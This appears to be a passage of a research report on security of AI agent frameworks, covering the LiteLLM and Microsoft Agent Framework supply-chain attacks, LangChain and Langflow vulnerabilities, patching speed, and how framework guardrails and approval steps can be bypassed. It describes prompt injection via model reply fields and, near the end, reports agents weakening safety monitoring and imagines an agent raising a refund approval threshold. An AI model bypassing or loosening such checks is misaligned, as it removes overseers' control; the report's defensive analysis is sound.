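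The malicious LiteLLM releases were available for longer than the shortest estimates. LiteLLM wrote that they were live for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch at first put the quarantine at 11:25, 46 minutes after the first upload. But FutureSearch's engineer downloaded version 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58, and LiteLLM's own notice warned anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00.

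Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives the longest estimate, about 5.5 hours, because it counts until PyPI deleted the two versions at around 16:00 rather than until the quarantine, which began almost three hours earlier. Dholakia and Jaff give the same time for the deletion. Sonatype's "at least two hours" is consistent with PyPI's figure, and the estimate of approximately three hours in Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) is close to it.

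The quarantine covered the whole package, and according to HackerNoon (2026) no version of LiteLLM could be downloaded while it lasted. Even organisations that had pinned an older version, and so were safe from the theft, could not rebuild their agents unless they had kept a local copy.

### Downloads and affected organisations

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious releases during the window of 2 hours and 32 minutes. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be about 260,000 installations in the window. PyPI infers from this that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

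PyPI's figure is much lower than FutureSearch's count, in which 88% of dependent packages would have allowed the malicious releases. FutureSearch left out the version pins that applications set themselves, so PyPI's figure is better for estimating damage, although it does not cover agents that were already running and were not rebuilt that day.

FutureSearch's widely repeated total of 46,996 downloads covers only the first 46 minutes of the window, when downloads of the malicious releases averaged about 1,020 a minute. PyPI's total implies an average of about 680 a minute for the rest of it. The rate may have fallen because companies started to block the releases, or because demand for LiteLLM was lower at that time of day.

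These totals include repeated downloads and downloads by security companies studying the releases, so none of them is a count of victims. Version 1.82.7, which accounted for 14,532 of the first 46,996 downloads, stole credentials only from programs that loaded LiteLLM's server component, while version 1.82.8 could steal them whenever Python started. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 downloads of 1.82.8 through pip as a separate environment in which the code ran, but that figure is better read as an upper limit on the number of environments in which those downloads ran.

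A later estimate is much larger. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an August entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The figures appear without attribution in an AI-generated summary, and their origin is unknown.

PyPI recorded only about 119,000 downloads of the malicious releases, so the figure of 434,000 pipelines must include some that did not download one from PyPI. The figure averages about 174 pipelines per organisation, so it may include every pipeline in each organisation that had some contact with the releases. It could also include pipelines that ran the compromised Trivy or received LiteLLM from a company's internal copy. The summary describes credentials as exposed and does not give a number of confirmed thefts. Both figures are therefore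 best treated as rough estimates of exposure, and the pipeline figure is the less reliable.

### Frameworks that brought LiteLLM in

LiteLLM warned in its notice that agent frameworks and orchestration tools could have installed the package for people who never chose it. Those with known links to LiteLLM include CrewAI, LangChain (through langchain-litellm), and frameworks from Google and OpenAI.

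These links do not show which frameworks delivered a malicious release. CrewAI, for example, pins LiteLLM strictly, which may have kept the malicious releases out. Neither LiteLLM nor FutureSearch names the frameworks that delivered one or describes what those frameworks changed afterwards. FutureSearch did publish a tool for developers to check individual packages.

LiteLLM's response is better documented. The company replaced its keys, paused releases, hired Google's security subsidiary Mandiant to investigate, and began separating the steps of its pipeline and adopting short-lived publishing credentials. On 30 March it announced a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline.

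### The second attack on LiteLLM

Less than seven months later, attackers published another malicious release. LiteLLM's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a configuration file that someone at the company had put in a public repository in May. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running coding agents. Staff quickly noticed and removed the file, but never revoked the key.

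On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter that system and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The experimental agents needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one gave control over all of the company's repositories. The attacker could therefore use it to attack LiteLLM, a package on which many other agents depend.

LiteLLM's release process normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. A few days earlier, LiteLLM had relaxed that rule to publish fixes more often, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the original rule anyway.

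The malicious release appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00 and PyPI had frozen the release by 13:23, so it was available for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. This time the attackers also published malicious versions of the ready-made server images, which stayed up until 14:20. Pinned dependencies had protected those images in March, but did not in October because the attackers controlled the build process.

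*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz recognised this as a common crime in which someone runs AI models on a stolen account and the owner is billed. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in connected to the release.

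Martin does not say who carried out the October attack. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March campaign.

### Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft Agent Framework is the successor to Microsoft's earlier frameworks Semantic Kernel and AutoGen. Wiz researchers McCarthy, Piper and Read (2026) report in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* that malicious releases appeared on PyPI at 20:35 and 21:08 UTC on 17 November, and that both were gone by about 21:30.

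The exposure was shorter than these 55 minutes. *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives more exact times from the security company StepSecurity, which reported that PyPI quarantined the first release at 21:06 and the second at 21:16. People could install the first for 31 minutes and the second for eight, or 39 minutes in total. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* is consistent with these times, as the company found at 21:13 that the first release was gone and the second was the newest version.

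The attackers could still publish after PyPI quarantined the first release, and they uploaded the second about two minutes later. Users were unlikely to notice either release, because both used the genuine version of the framework's core package and applications continued to work normally.

McCarthy, Piper and Read found no matching release in Microsoft's public code, which suggests that someone uploaded the packages outside the normal process. StepSecurity reported that a new maintainer account had joined the project shortly before the uploads, but Cornelißen found no other source confirming this. The news site The Register suggested that the attackers had used an administrator's account, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), but this was also unconfirmed. As of 22 November, KBY Technologies had found only one public comment from Microsoft,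 which said that the company had made some repositories private while it investigated malicious content.

The attackers collected the stolen data through a free online service that stores only a limited number of messages. McCarthy, Piper and Read established that the service had captured at most 50 transmissions. The attackers' choice of service, not any defence, limited how many victims' credentials they obtained. Each transmission could also contain several working keys, including some for accessing cloud accounts or publishing other packages.

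Another Microsoft package, durabletask, had suffered a similar attack in May. It is an orchestration library for long sequences of steps that must survive failures, and developers use it for much besides AI. Halting Problems' *Microsoft DurableTask Python SDK PyPI Hijacking* lists three malicious releases, which the attackers uploaded with stolen publishing credentials, bypassing Microsoft's build process. StepSecurity dates the attack to 19 May and found that attackers used the same contributor's account again in June. The June incident affected 73 of Microsoft's open-source projects, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Microsoft notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the altered code. McCarthy, Piper and Read have not linked the November attack to durabletask.

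### Estimating the exposure to Agent Framework

Nobody has published a count of how often people downloaded the malicious releases of Agent Framework, but the earlier formula for affected deployments allows an estimate if download figures stand in for the unknown number of users:

affected installations = downloads per hour × hours available × share taking the newest version × share in which the release takes effect

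McCarthy, Piper and Read give about 41,000 downloads a week, or about 244 an hour. At that rate, there would have been about 220 downloads in a 55-minute window, or about 160 in the more exact 39 minutes.

Those totals set the last two factors to 1. If 40–50% of installations took the newest version, as PyPI found for LiteLLM, the estimate falls to between 60 and 80. It depends on several assumptions:

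- Downloads arrive evenly throughout the week. The attack took place on a Tuesday, during working hours in the United States, when demand is probably above average. If all downloads took place on weekdays, the rate would be 342 an hour and 39 minutes would bring about 220 downloads, of which some 90 to 110 would be of the newest version.
- Users of Agent Framework pin versions about as often as users of LiteLLM. There is no direct evidence for this.
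- Each download leads to one installation. Repeated downloads would make the true number smaller, and copies of one download on many machines would make it larger.
- The release takes effect wherever someone installs it. This is close to the truth here, because the code ran whenever Python started.

The LiteLLM attacks provide a rough test of the method. Based on LiteLLM's average of 17.5 million installations a week, with 45% taking the newest version, the method predicts about 36,000 malicious downloads in the first 46 minutes of the March attack. FutureSearch counted 47,000. The method predicts about 80,000 for the October attack using the same figures, but Wiz counted 49,000. LiteLLM's popularity may have changed after March, and more of its users may have pinned versions. The March test is not independent, because the 45% comes from that attack. Errors of this size suggest that the estimate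 for Agent Framework could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but probably not by a factor of ten.

The limit of 50 captured transmissions does not test the estimate. A single machine could send its data more than once, and KBY Technologies reports that when JFrog, another security company, checked the collecting service, it was refusing messages. The attackers may therefore have received data from fewer than 50 victims and tried to steal it from more.

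### Did popularity increase the damage or speed up detection?

| | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Agent Framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual weekly downloads | 15–20 million | probably similar | 41,000 |
| Exposure window on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 43 min | 39 min |
| Downloads of the bad releases | over 119,000 | about 49,000 | about 60–220 (estimate) |
| Earliest known detection | within seconds (Sonatype) | about 80 min (LiteLLM) | within 3 min (Endor Labs) |
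| Known harm | credentials exposed, total thefts unknown | attackers tested stolen cloud credentials | at most 50 transmissions captured |

LiteLLM's greater popularity put more people at risk. LiteLLM usually had about 430 times as many downloads as Agent Framework. Assuming that users of both pin versions equally often, a malicious release of LiteLLM therefore reached as many installations in 5.5 seconds as one of Agent Framework did in 39 minutes. Faster detection could not realistically make up for that difference.

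There is less evidence that popularity helped with detection. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March, but at the average rate for the window, there were about 60,000 downloads before the first report, which itself depended on a bug that made a laptop unusable. A package with more users has more people who might notice something odd, but that is of limited help if the malicious code has no noticeable effects.

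Automated scanners can detect malicious releases of packages that have few users. Endor Labs detected both malicious releases of Agent Framework within three minutes, by which time the first had probably been downloaded only about a dozen times. Security companies may have watched this package more closely because it carried Microsoft's name, so an equally small package from an unknown maintainer might not have received the same attention.

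The least popular of these packages had the shortest window, the opposite of what one would expect if popularity were the main influence on how quickly malicious releases are removed. But three attacks are too few to establish a trend, and PyPI and the security companies had months of practice by November. In the March campaign, a package that probably has far fewer users than LiteLLM took longer to remove. The attackers published malicious releases of this package, telnyx, which is for telephone services, on 27 March. According to PyPI, the first report took 1 hour and 45 minutes and the quarantine 3 hours and 42 minutes, both longer than for LiteLLM three days before.

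Much of the exposure came after someone had detected the attack. In March, almost two hours passed between the public scanner's alert and the quarantine, and in November PyPI took nearly half an hour to act after Endor Labs detected the first release. If PyPI had quarantined the first LiteLLM release three minutes after its upload, there would have been roughly 3,000 malicious downloads instead of 119,000. Even 3,000 is at least ten times the estimate for Agent Framework.

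## Flaws in framework code and how fast they are patched

A malicious release usually stays in the registry for hours, but an accidental flaw can go unnoticed in a framework for years. Once someone finds it, the maintainers normally publish an advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected and repaired versions. The flaw also receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that people can refer to it consistently. These public records describe the software in detail but don't cover the organisations that run it.

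### What a vulnerability record contains

CVE-2025-68664 is a flaw in langchain-core, which holds the building blocks that LangChain's packages share. The project's own advisory (GitHub, 2025), the CVE list entry (MITRE, 2025) and the entry from the group behind Python's packaging tools (PyPA, 2026) are all titled *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* and rate the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

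GitHub published its entry for the flaw on the evening of 23 December 2025 and MITRE published its own four hours later, but PyPA's entry is dated 29 June 2026. A scanner that relied only on PyPA's database could have missed the flaw for about six months.

The package's name can also cause confusion. MITRE's record gives the product as "langchain", but the version numbers belong to langchain-core, and the two packages have separate version numbering. In a case study of the flaw, Microsoft published a search for customers to find affected computers. It checks any package with "langchain" in its name against langchain-core's version numbers, so it could flag a connecting package that never had the flaw.

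The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines eight ratings. An attacker can exploit the LangChain flaw over a network without special conditions, an account or any action by a user, and the harm can spread beyond the faulty component. The possible loss is high for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability. A formula turns these ratings into 3.9 points for ease of attack and 4.7 for impact, adds them, multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the harm can spread, and rounds up to 9.3.

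The score would fall to 8.5 if attackers needed an ordinary user account, but it would still be 9.3 if the package had ten users instead of millions, because none of the eight ratings depends on the number of installations. Kodem's *CVE-2026-33017*, a security vendor's page about another flaw, similarly distinguishes the score, which reflects the worst case, from a user's actual risk, which depends on whether the vulnerable code is present and reachable.

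### The flaw in LangChain Core

To stream or save an agent's work, LangChain converts its internal objects into plain data and later converts them back. It uses a reserved marker to identify its own objects in that data. The code that wrote the data did not neutralise this marker when it appeared in outside input, so LangChain could load an outsider's input as one of its own objects when it read the data back. Microsoft describes this as a classic failure to keep data separate from control signals.

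An attacker could use the flaw to read environment variables, where the example online shop keeps its model provider's key. They could also make LangChain create other objects from its approved packages, and some of these objects open files or contact other computers. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, reports that an attacker could obtain secrets even without seeing the agent's replies. The researcher did not find a way to run arbitrary code through the flaw alone, but thought it possible if the application later used a restored object in a certain way.

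According to GitHub's advisory, the most common attack route is through the extra fields that accompany a language model's reply. An attacker can influence these fields by prompt injection, which means planting text that the model follows as an instruction. The shop's developers might be vulnerable even if they never knowingly load data from a stranger, because they trust data that their own framework saved.

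Two teams running the same version of langchain-core could face different risks, depending on which features they used. The advisory lists 12 affected uses, including an older way of streaming events, log streaming, one message history component, some caches, and loading material from LangChain's online hub. The newer way of streaming events is not vulnerable. Cyata warns that a quick look through the code may miss some vulnerable paths and recommends updating in any case.

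The researcher reported the flaw on 4 December 2025 through Huntr, a platform that pays for such reports, and LangChain's maintainers acknowledged it the next day. The public advisory followed on 23 December, 19 days after the report, with patched versions for both series of langchain-core in use (0.3.81 and 1.2.5). That date comes from the databases; Cyata gives 24 December.

The maintainers repaired the missing step and also changed three defaults:

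- LangChain now restores only objects on a short approved list, unless the developer extends it.
- It no longer fills in secrets from environment variables unless the developer turns this on. Before the patch, it did so by default.
- It blocks a type of prompt template that can run code.

Every deployment that updates gets the safer defaults, but the advisory calls them breaking changes for some applications, such as those that save custom objects. Most users do not have to change anything, but a cautious team would want to test the update first, which may have taken longer because it came out two days before Christmas.

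Even after the new defaults, some of LangChain's own code still restored data with the broad list of approved objects instead of the short one. Safety's *langchain-core*, a vulnerability database page, lists this later flaw, CVE-2026-44843, in versions up to 1.3.2. Teams that updated promptly in December therefore had to update again.

LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw, which the maintainers disclosed after the same researcher's report. A company that ran its main agent on the Python version and a backup on the JavaScript version would have had similar weaknesses in both, because the packages share a design even though they come from different registries.

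Cyata counts about 98 million downloads of LangChain in the month before the advisory and 847 million in total. These figures do not measure how many agents used any of the 12 features.

There is also no good evidence about attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds its own assessments to CVE records, noted that a public demonstration of this flaw existed but recorded no active exploitation. It made that assessment on 24 December, a day after publication, so it is weak evidence that nobody used the flaw later.

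### Langflow and the 20-hour figure

Langflow is a tool for building agents by connecting components on a screen, and it usually runs as a server. In March 2026 its maintainers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-33017, that let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without a password. MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.3. The LangChain flaw also scores 9.3, but on an older version of the scale, where Langflow's flaw scores 9.8 according to Shodan's *CVE-2026-33017*.

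News reports said that attackers exploited the flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* traces this figure to the security company Sysdig, which had set up honeypots, decoy servers built to attract attackers. GitHub's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) dates the advisory to 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attempt at 16:04 the next day, 19 hours and 59 minutes later.

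The 20-hour figure is well documented, but it measures attempts on decoy systems (honeypots), not break-ins at real organisations. Sysdig set up the honeypots only after the advisory appeared, so they would have missed any attack in the first hours, and the true interval may have been shorter.

There may have been very few attackers. Sysdig saw six source addresses in 48 hours, but four sent identical requests and probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent data to the same server and may also have shared an operator. The first requests only tested whether a server was vulnerable, and the first theft of environment variables came almost 25 hours after the advisory. But no public exploit code was available when the attempts began, so the advisory seems to have given the attackers enough information to write their own.

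CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw by adding it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March. The agency did not name victims or publish its evidence, and MITRE's record of the flaw links to Sysdig's report, so the confirmation may not be independent of that report. Orca Security provides other evidence of real victims, describing malware that used the flaw to mine cryptocurrency on Langflow servers and collect their passwords and keys.

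### A repaired version that was still vulnerable

LangChain's users could install a repaired version when they learned of the flaw. Langflow's users had to wait.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March | GitHub publishes the advisory |
| 18 March | Sysdig's honeypots record the first attempts |
| 20 March | MITRE publishes the CVE record |
| 25 March | CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| 26 March | JFrog reports that the supposed fix does not work |
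| 8 April | CISA's deadline for action |
| 13 April | Langflow announces version 1.9, which contains the fix |

Anyone who watched only CVE records would have learned of the flaw about a day and a half after the first attempts on the honeypots. They could then easily have installed the wrong version. The release notes for version 1.8.2 listed a fix, and the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's database listed that version as safe. The maintainers' own advisory gave 1.9.0 as the fixed version, but 1.9.0 did not yet have a stable release.

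*Langflow CVE-2026-33017* (Engelberg and Ouzan, 2026) showed that version 1.8.2 was still vulnerable. The two JFrog researchers ran a public demonstration of the attack against it, and the attack worked on both the PyPI package and the official ready-made image. A day earlier, users had asked for that image so that they could upgrade to a version they thought was safe. The maintainers quickly corrected the database after hearing from JFrog, but MITRE's record, last updated in May, still labels a link to 1.8.2 as a patch.

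Until April, users could install a development version that contained the fix, restrict access to their servers, or stop using Langflow. CISA's instructions, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), were likewise to take protective measures or stop using the product. Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9 five days after the 8 April deadline and 27 days after the advisory. During those 27 days, pinning the newest release or updating every day would not have helped, because every stable release was vulnerable.

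### Which types of flaw are common

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, by Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), offers a wider view. The researchers searched GitHub's database for advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that contained terms such as "llm", "openai" or "langchain". They found 295, which concerned 133 packages, and read each package's documentation to see whether it was really language-model software:

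| Type of package | Packages | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Built for language models, such as LangChain and LiteLLM | 84 | 226 |
| General tools often used with them, such as databases | 16 | 34 |
| Unrelated software | 33 | 35 |

The most common type of flaw was code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's own code. It appeared 24 times, while command injection and unsafe restoring of saved data appeared 22 times each. Langflow's flaw is an example of code injection, and LangChain's is an example of unsafe restoring. The advisories carry 99 different labels for flaw type, and even the most common label appears in only about 8% of the advisories.

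Shifat and colleagues conclude that language-model software has the same kinds of coding errors as other software. This is plausible, but the labels come from an existing catalogue of weaknesses, so counting them could hardly have revealed a new kind. The labels also omit how an attacker reaches the error. "Unsafe restoring of saved data" accurately describes the LangChain flaw, but omits that a language model's reply can carry the attack.

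Two of the researchers independently classified a random sample of 100 advisories from the first two groups using a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. They assigned 44 to the supply chain, 20 to agents with too much power to act and 18 to prompt injection, and 37 had more than one label. The supply-chain category includes ordinary flaws in plugins and orchestration libraries, and arguably any flaw in a shared package belongs there, so the figure does not mean that 44 packages contained malicious code.

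About 65% of the entries were rated high or critical, and about 20% had no fix listed in the database when the researchers collected the data. The database's listing of a fix for Langflow was misleading for a time.

The study cannot identify the packages most likely to cause simultaneous failures. Pydantic, for example, would appear in it only if an advisory mentioned language models. A package with many advisories is also not necessarily unusually unsafe, because more people may simply be looking for flaws in it. Cyata's researcher found plenty of earlier research on the security of LangChain's tools and integrations, but very little on its core, where this flaw had gone unnoticed for two and a half years. LangChain paid $4,000 for the report, while its earlier rewards on Huntr had been at most $125. If higher payments attract more researchers, LangChain will have more advisories and probably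 safer code.

### Packages that require or allow a vulnerable version

An advisory for one package matters to everything that depends on it. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) simulated the installation of 378,573 packages from PyPI to see which versions of their dependencies each would accept. In the study's terms, a package *requires* a vulnerable version of a dependency when every version it accepts is vulnerable, and *allows* one when only some are.

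Of the packages studied, 4,655 (1.2%) require a vulnerable version of some dependency and another 141,044 (37%) allow one. The first group is harder to repair because users cannot install a safe version of the dependency until someone changes the package that requires it.

The shop's agent uses LangChain 1.2.15, which accepts langchain-core versions from 1.2.10 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. The December flaw affects 1.x versions before 1.2.5, so this requirement excludes it. The later flaw affects versions up to 1.3.2, so the requirement allows some vulnerable versions. A new installation would normally get the latest version, which is not affected, but if version 1.3.0 is already installed, pip leaves it in place because it meets the requirement.

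The 37% figure therefore overstates how many packages would bring a vulnerable version into a new installation. A broad version range lets in a malicious release because that release is the newest version, but old flaws are usually fixed in the newest version.

Both counts are too low in another respect. Mahon and colleagues used only 67 vulnerabilities, which they found by searching for "Python library" and checking the results by hand. PyPA's database lacked 26 of these, so its six-month delay over LangChain was not an isolated gap.

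### How quickly users install fixes

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 repositories of open-source language models. These hold code for models, not agents, but they use many Python packages and their history is public. Only nine (17.3%) had any accepted changes that dealt with vulnerabilities. Of those changes, 79% updated a dependency, and half of the version updates came within 11 days of a safe version's release.

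The 11-day figure leaves out repositories that never updated. Liu and colleagues also report that 75.8% of the repositories with a list of requirements named at least one vulnerable version. They count 30 repositories with such a list, but no whole number out of 30 gives 75.8%. The percentage does match 25 out of 33. With either count, the share would be closer to half if it were measured against all 52 repositories.

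Two other results help estimate the share of users running an affected version, which is one factor in the earlier formula for affected deployments. In packages with known vulnerabilities, a median of 87.5% of versions were affected. Half of the vulnerabilities stayed undisclosed for more than 56 months after the first affected version, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. LangChain's two and a half years were not unusually long by this standard. The share of versions affected may differ from the share of users affected, but the results support the assumption that most users of a package have a flaw when it becomes public.

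Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for the agent frameworks themselves, such as what share of LangChain or Langflow deployments installed the repaired versions, or when. Microsoft's scanners can identify computers with vulnerable versions of langchain-core, so the company could estimate this for its own customers, but its case study gives no numbers. Downloads of each version would show how many new installations were safe, but not how many old agents were still running.

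Sysdig puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days for organisations in general. It also cites the Zero Day Clock project, which found that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because the data can't yet include flaws from 2024 that attackers will first exploit several years later.

### When a shared flaw causes simultaneous failures

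Unlike malicious code, a flaw does nothing until someone exploits it, and an attacker has to reach each deployment separately. Attacks on Langflow are easy to automate because a vulnerable server responds to requests from anyone. Orca Security reports that about 7,000 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet. At one request per second, a single attacker could try all of them in under two hours.

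The number of servers at risk could be higher or lower. Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027*, an article about a different Langflow flaw, attributes a count of about 7,000 to the scanning company Censys. The article notes that this count excludes servers behind firewalls, which an attacker already inside the network might reach. Some of the 7,000 may also have had other protection.

LangChain has far more users, but an attacker cannot find its agents by scanning for a particular kind of server. The attacker has to get text to each agent's model, and the agent has to use one of the affected features. Many agents could fail together if they all read the same poisoned web page, but one message to the shop's customer service would affect only the shop. So the flaw in the less popular package was probably more likely to cause many break-ins within a few days, even though both flaws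 scored 9.3.

Faster updates would do little against the very first attacks. Suppose that a working fix is available on the day of the advisory and that deployments install it at a steady rate:

| Half of deployments updated after | Still vulnerable after 20 hours | Still vulnerable after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 95% | 15% |
| 20 days | 97% | 35% |

At either patching rate, nearly every deployment would still have the flaw when the first attacks began. The faster rate would more than halve the number still vulnerable a month later. But Langflow's first stable release with a working fix came almost four weeks after the advisory, so for most of that month its users had no fixed stable version to install.

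## Whether guardrails inside a framework resist tampering

A framework's guardrails, such as the refund approval step in the online shop's agent, help only if customers, other packages and the agent itself cannot bypass or disable them.

Security engineers have had a standard for such checks since 1972, when a panel advising the US Air Force studied computers that people with different security clearances would share. Some users could write their own programs, and the panel wanted a design that would stay secure even if one of them was hostile. The operating systems of the time couldn't meet that requirement. They had 100,000 or more instructions, most of which ran with full privileges, so a mistake almost anywhere could give an attacker control of the machine.

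The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against what its user may do. It set three requirements:

- The system always invokes the monitor, so no access bypasses it.
- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test it thoroughly.

### The refund approval as a reference monitor

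According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the agent pauses for approval only for tools that the developer has listed. If the shop later adds a tool that issues store credit and forgets to list it, that tool runs without approval. The approval step also covers only calls that pass through the agent's loop, so another package in the same process can bypass it by using the payment key to contact the payment service directly.

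Tampering is possible for the same reason. Python lets code from one package replace functions in another while the program is running, and many testing and monitoring tools rely on this. Any of the 31 or more packages behind the shop's agent could therefore disable the approval step. The 1972 panel had seen a similar arrangement at some Air Force commands, which had placed large software packages between their applications and the operating system. The panel thought these packages gave some security among well-behaved users but little against a hostile programmer.

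The approval rule is only a line or two of the shop's code, but it is harder to verify than it seems because its effect also depends on LangChain's middleware, on LangGraph, which stores the paused run, and on every other package that could interfere with them. Even correct code can behave in ways a developer would not expect. Suppose the shop requires approval only for refunds above $100 and converts foreign prices at the current exchange rate. LangChain evaluates such a condition once before pausing and again when the agent resumes. If a refund is worth $101 at the first check but $99 at the second, it goes ahead even if the reviewer rejected it. LangChain warns developers that the condition must give the same result both times.

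Another documented problem arises when a reviewer answers several requests together in the mode LangChain recommends for new agents. If one answer is invalid, the approved refunds can go through while the requests still appear pending. A reviewer who then approves them again would pay those customers twice.

The approval step therefore meets none of the three requirements. But the panel wrote them to address a hostile programmer with access to the machine, and most customers who contact the shop can only send text. A guardrail can be useful against those customers even if it would not stop a malicious package.

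### How four frameworks arrange their checks

LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft Agent Framework all leave it to developers to add guardrails to their agents, but they differ in which actions those guardrails cover.

LangChain's *Guardrails* distinguishes fixed rules, such as a search for card numbers, from checks by a second language model. Fixed rules are fast and predictable but can miss subtle problems, while model-based checks find more of these but are slower and cost more. Developers can place either kind before or after the whole run, or around each model or tool call. LangChain's ready-made check for personal data covers only users' messages by default, so if the shop's order lookup returned another customer's address, the check would not remove it unless the developers had also switched it on for tool results or replies.

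OpenAI's guardrails include separate checks for the user's input, the final output and individual tools. When several agents work together, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that gives the final answer, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put a check next to any tool that has side effects. Tool checks apply to functions the developer wrote. As of March 2026, they did not cover tools that OpenAI hosts or built-in tools for running commands, editing files and controlling a computer, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. They also don't cover handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another.

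In the JavaScript version of the SDK, input checks run at the same time as the agent by default, to save time. If a check takes two seconds and the agent issues a refund after one, the check can stop the run but is too late to stop the refund. Developers can avoid this with a setting that makes the agent wait for the check to finish.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can run inside a LangChain agent, where its *Agent Middleware* places checks before and after every model call, including the calls between tool uses. For example, a check can examine the model's request to issue a refund before LangChain runs the refund tool. Although NVIDIA supplies the checks, they still depend on LangChain's loop to run them.

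In Microsoft Agent Framework, developers can add checks around the whole run, each tool call or each request to the model. Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* explains that a check can block a tool call by not passing it on. Approval is a separate setting for each function, and according to Microsoft's *Tool approval*, the application that calls the agent has to collect the user's answer. One of Microsoft's sample programs turns approval off to keep the example short and includes a comment that developers should require it in production. Anyone who copies the sample and overlooks the comment will have a tool that runs without approval.

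| | Where checks can run | Main limit on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | before or after the run, and around model and tool calls | approval covers only listed tools |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | on the first input, the final output and individual tools | tool checks exclude hosted and built-in tools |
| NeMo Guardrails in LangChain | before and after every model call | covers model calls, not the tool's own execution |
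| Microsoft Agent Framework | around runs, tool calls and model requests | approval is set separately for each function |

In all four, the settings are part of the application. Anyone who can change the application's code can change them, and so can any package running in the same process.

Because guardrails are optional, some agents may have few or none. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a program that maps an agent's parts from its source code. They tried it on 60 public projects built with LangChain, LangGraph, OpenAI's SDK or CrewAI. In the 59 it could process, it found 314 tools and other capabilities but only 60 control policies, including approvals, guardrails and permission checks. These counts do not show how many tools lacked protection, because one policy can cover several tools, harmless tools may need none, and a project may enforce its limits in another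 system.

### What happens when a check breaks

A check that relies on a language model can fail if the model is unavailable or someone has misspelled its name. The agent then either continues without the check (failing open) or stops (failing closed).

OpenAI also publishes a separate Guardrails library, which in October 2025 failed open by default. If a check could not run, the library reported that it had found no problem. This setting, which OpenAI calls "fail-safe", keeps the agent available. But a company that misspelled a model name could run its agent for months without a working check unless someone noticed the errors.

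If checks fail open, a single outage can also leave agents at many organisations running unchecked. Suppose 1,000 shops run their agents on various models but use the same small model for checking. If that model's provider has an outage, most of the agents continue to issue refunds without the check. If the checks failed closed, all the agents would stop issuing refunds until the outage ended. Failing closed is probably better for refunds, because customers can wait an hour, but a hospital might prefer failing open for an agent that passes on urgent messages.

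For agents that do authorised security testing, OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. It also recommends limits on files, networks and accounts that do not depend on the agent's own checks.

### Three kinds of interference

How well the refund approval holds up depends on what interferes with it.

Misleading input is text that causes a model to make the wrong decision. A customer's message might lead the agent to request an unjustified refund, or lead a model-based check to allow one. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises designers to assume that anything an agent can do for a user could also result from a model's mistake or from instructions an attacker has planted.

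Other code in the same process can alter a guardrail's code or settings. A malicious release of any package in the agent could bypass the guardrail or change its result, without needing to deceive a model.

An agent can also weaken the check through its own tools. Suppose the shop has a second agent that maintains the first and can edit its settings. If someone tells the second agent to clear a backlog of refunds, it might raise the approval threshold from $100 to $1,000. No attacker is involved, and the agent uses only tools that the shop provided. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

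### Four places for the refund rule

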